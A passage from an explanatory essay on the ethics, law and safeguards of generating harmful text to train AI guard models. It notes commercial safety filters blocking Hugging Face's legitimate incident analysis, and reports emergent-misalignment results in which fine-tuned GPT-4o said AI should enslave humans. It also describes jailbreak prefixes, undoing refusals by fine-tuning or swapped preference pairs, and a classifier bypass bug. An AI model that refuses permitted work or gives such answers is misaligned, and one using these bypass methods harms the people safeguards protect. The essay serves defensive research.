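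| Human-written text | Test sets, and examples for a model to imitate or rewrite | Anyone with a public dataset or money for writers and labellers | It is expensive to collect and label |

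## Ethical and legal questions

A builder who has a source of harmful text still has to decide whether to make the text, what to publish and whose permission to get. The argument for making it is that guard models need harmful examples, and guards trained on them can block most jailbreaks. If a model writes the examples, people don't have to spend their working days writing threats. Lee and colleagues say in their ethics statement that a small guard is affordable for organisations with limited infrastructure.

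### Objections to the practice

Researchers who jailbreak a model to build a defence also show other people how to jailbreak it. Publishing the basic prefix adds little to this risk because it was already known. According to Struppek and colleagues, Vega and colleagues had shown in 2023, a year before HarmAug, that simple prefixes worked on early open-weight models. Publishing refinements is riskier. Struppek and colleagues found that prefixes tailored to a particular reasoning model could succeed where generic ones failed, so a published tailored prefix may give attackers something new.

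A less harmful method might be enough in some cases. Random edits to existing requests, which need no jailbreak, gave half of HarmAug's gain in average AUPRC. HarmAug's larger gain is a fair reason to use the prefix, but a builder who needs only a modest improvement, or who already has plenty of human-written text, has less reason to use it.

The finished guard can also help attackers. In HarmAug's red-teaming test, using the guard roughly halved the time needed to train a program that writes harmful requests. Lee and colleagues wanted to find a model's weaknesses before release, but someone could use the same program against a model already in service. The extra danger is small because the teacher guard is also public and gave an attacker better results, though it was slower.

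### What to publish

Lee and colleagues released the code, the guard model and the synthetic dataset, and their paper prints the full request and the prefix. Their ethics statement covers the guard's benefits for safety, cost and the environment, but doesn't mention that the method is a jailbreak or that other people could misuse the released prompts.

Pletenev and colleagues more candidly acknowledge that people can misuse their method, which disables refusals, to generate harmful content, and they call for responsible research. But they also published their code for generating abusive text, so their release was no more cautious than HarmAug's.

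Anthropic withheld more than Lee and colleagues did. *Constitutional Classifiers* omits some details of the method "to preserve system security", though it includes the full lists of harmful and harmless categories. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Anthropic was developing its classifiers to protect a commercial product, and an attacker who knew exactly how they were trained could look for gaps.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from reproducing a result, and so from checking it. Anthropic partly made up for this by inviting 405 people to attack the system and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. One participant's report seemed at first to describe such a jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Outsiders can therefore find faults in a defence without seeing its training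 data, if the developer lets them test it.

Struppek and colleagues described all 23 kinds of prefix, with examples, but censored and shortened the harmful answers they printed. Readers can see how the tests worked without getting the weapons information the models produced. A dataset builder could similarly publish the pipeline, the error rates and the trained guard while limiting access to the text itself.

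### Requests and answers

The harm a release could do depends heavily on whether it contains requests or answers. Anthropic's researchers argue that a model gives an unskilled person significant help with a weapon only if that person can reliably get accurate information from it, because they can't check it themselves. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and its answers must be detailed, specific and correct.

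A harmful request meets none of these conditions. Someone who reads 100,000 questions about dangerous subjects learns what people might ask but almost nothing about how to cause harm. An attacker could still save some work by using the requests as a ready-made list for testing jailbreaks, but researchers have already published many such lists.

Harmful answers might meet these conditions, depending on which model wrote them. The answers in HarmAug's training data came from a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, an old and fairly weak model, but Struppek and colleagues collected answers from a strong model and expect most of them to be correct. Quality checks increase the danger, because using software to remove false or unworkable steps, perhaps to get better preference pairs, makes the collection of instructions more useful to a criminal.

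This distinction works for weapons or fraud, where the harm comes from what people do with the information, but not for abuse. A racist insult can hurt the person who reads it without containing accurate information, and someone could post a dataset of insults directly on a social network.

### Training a model on the data

People can also fine-tune another model on harmful answers to remove its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. The share of their test instructions that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

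HarmAug got its harmful answers from a model altered in the same way, so a small harmful dataset can be used to produce a much larger one.

Preference pairs carry this risk too. If someone swaps the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, the model learns to comply with requests it would otherwise have learned to refuse.

If ten examples are enough to undo a model's safety training, withholding a large dataset gives little protection. An attacker could write ten by hand, or download an abliterated model and skip the training. A company that sells fine-tuning can do more by screening the data customers upload and testing the resulting models.

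Training on harmful text can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who called this "emergent misalignment", fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class.

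In the last comparison, the flawed code was the same and only the request differed, which suggests that the model learned something from the deception as well as from the flaws. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what someone would get from a guard dataset. Those models accepted more harmful requests than the insecure-code models but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. A leaked set of harmful answers would therefore probably damage a model's refusals more than its general behaviour, although harmful answers that deceive the user might damage both.

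Neither effect is a concern for HarmAug's own student, which cannot write a reply and so has no refusals to lose.

### Licences and terms of use

Someone who builds harmful training data for a good purpose may still break a contract. In 2024, 23 researchers and other experts published a paper arguing for legal protection for people who evaluate AI in good faith, and more than 350 people signed a related open letter that March. According to Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, the paper found that the terms of service for popular models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, often prohibited such work. Researchers who break these terms risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

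The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 bans jailbreaking the company's models to get harmful output "without prior authorization", so a researcher can ask for permission first. OpenAI's 2025 terms prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures and from using its models' output to develop competing models. It is unclear whether a guard for one profession competes with OpenAI, which offers its own moderation tool. Companies revise these documents often, so a builder has to read the version in force when the work starts.

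Downloaded models come with licences instead. Google's February 2024 policy for Gemma bans attempts to get around safety filters or to make the model break the policy's other rules. Meta's licence for Llama 3, the model that wrote HarmAug's refusals, bars people from using the model's output to improve any other large language model. It is debatable whether a 435-million-parameter classifier counts as one. Meta dropped this ban for Llama 3.1 and asked developers who distribute a model trained on its output to begin that model's name with "Llama". A pipeline like HarmAug combines text from several models, so its builder has to satisfy several licences.

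### Legal protection for researchers

American law protects security researchers better than it protects people who study harmful text. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the U.S. Copyright Office.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a copyright exemption to study biased, sexually explicit and other harmful output from generative AI. Opponents called the proposal too broad and premature. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption. It thought most of this research was already legal but certain prompts might break the law. The Register of Copyrights advised against it because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption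 wouldn't change. The Librarian of Congress agreed and suggested that Congress take up the issue.

The refusal helped researchers in one way. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Chopra report the office's view that researchers don't violate this part of the law just by using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around a limit on the number of requests. Geiger and Chopra, who write for the side that wanted the exemption, add that researchers still have no safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects them from legal action if they meet its conditions, and that other laws may still apply. The Register also confined her analysis to AI that companies offer as an online service, so she didn't consider someone who adds a prefix to a downloaded model, as Lee and colleagues did.

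According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The exemption for security research should therefore continue. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

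The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, raises similar problems. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to decline cases against people who do security research in good faith. But disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that this policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, and that the copyright exemption is no defence under other laws. Geiger and Chopra add that work on toxicity or discrimination may not count as security research.

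#### A voluntary safe harbour

Companies can offer researchers protection themselves. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, launched a standard promise of protection for companies to adopt, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the promise builds on the Justice Department's policy.

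Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company agrees not to sue or report people for good-faith research on its AI systems, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them from any terms of service that would restrict this research. The agreement doesn't bind anyone else, and it covers only research on the company's own systems that people report to the company while the program is running.

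A dataset builder may not qualify as a good-faith researcher under HackerOne's definition, which covers testing, investigating or correcting a possible flaw and requires that the results serve mainly to protect the AI system or its users. Someone who prefills a hosted model 100,000 times to train a guard for a different product is using a known flaw to produce training data, not testing for one. HackerOne also says that training a competing product may fall outside the definition, and it advises researchers who are unsure to contact the company first. Dataset builders should get the company's answer in writing.

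#### New laws for AI developers

By August 24, 2026, disclose.io had examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states, four of which had become law. None of the ten creates an offence or a safe harbour for researchers. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, usually defined as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Disclose.io expects the bills to have an indirect effect. Requiring developers to show how they reduce the risk of cyberattacks would give them another reason to refuse suspicious-looking requests, even from users who have permission for the work. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, for example, the safety filters of commercial models blocked its first attempts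 at analysis, and its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. People who build harmful datasets have the same incentive to avoid hosted models.

### The people who check the data

Having a model write harmful text spares people from writing it, but people still have to read some of it. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had paid a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a tool for detecting toxic text, similar to a guard model. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage about child abuse.

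Four interviews can't show how common such harm is. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist in Nairobi had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The moderators had viewed videos and images as well as text, and they were suing over their working conditions, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate among people who check text. Still, Perrigo's account is a good reason not to assume that text is harmless to the people who read it.

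Automatic labelling greatly reduces how much people have to read. Workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. At 200 a shift, one person would need 1,500 shifts to read HarmAug's 300,000 items, but only two to check a random sample of 400. HarmAug's requests are a sentence long, so both tasks would take less time, but the ratio between them would be the same.

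The most useful checks may also be the most unpleasant for reviewers. Sampling every topic separately shows them more rare and severe material than a random sample would, and asking them to settle disagreements between classifiers shows them the hardest cases. Employers can tell reviewers beforehand what they will read, let them refuse topics, limit their hours and pay for counselling. They can also use software to remove near-duplicates first, so that reviewers don't read the same threat repeatedly.

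### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to generate less harmful data. A builder can first list the subjects the data should cover, as Anthropic did, and generate nothing outside them. Some builders could perhaps leave out harmful answers altogether, since HarmAug's data improved its student model almost only on requests. Nobody has tested HarmAug's dataset without the answers, but a builder could try that first and generate answers only if the guard model needs them.

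Releasing harmful data under terms of use like those Choi and colleagues planned won't keep it from anyone willing to lie. American copyright rules set stricter terms for university researchers who analyse large collections of films. The university must keep the collection secure and admit only specified kinds of researcher, who have to log in over a secure connection. A university or research institute could hold harmful answers on the same terms while publishing the requests more freely.

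Documentation takes little effort and need not include any harmful text. A builder can record which models wrote and labelled the data, what method was used to get past refusals, what threshold and filters were applied, and how often human reviewers disagreed with the labels. Other people need this information to find problems like the refusal wording that caused WildGuard to make errors, and to work out which licences apply. Anthropic's researchers note that written categories also let anyone see what a classifier is meant to block.

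Many builders would not need the prefix if they had authorised access to an unrestricted model, which would also settle the question of permission. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US standards agency NIST recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers who act in good faith, and support for researchers vetted by a developer. It also suggests giving verified organisations access to sensitive abilities before other users. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not published a final version by August 2026.

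Disclose.io worries that such schemes favour people affiliated with an institution, and it wants developers to publish their criteria for "vetted" status so that others can qualify. Kwon, whose experiments explain much of how the prefix works, is an independent researcher and could easily be rejected if applicants had to name an employer.
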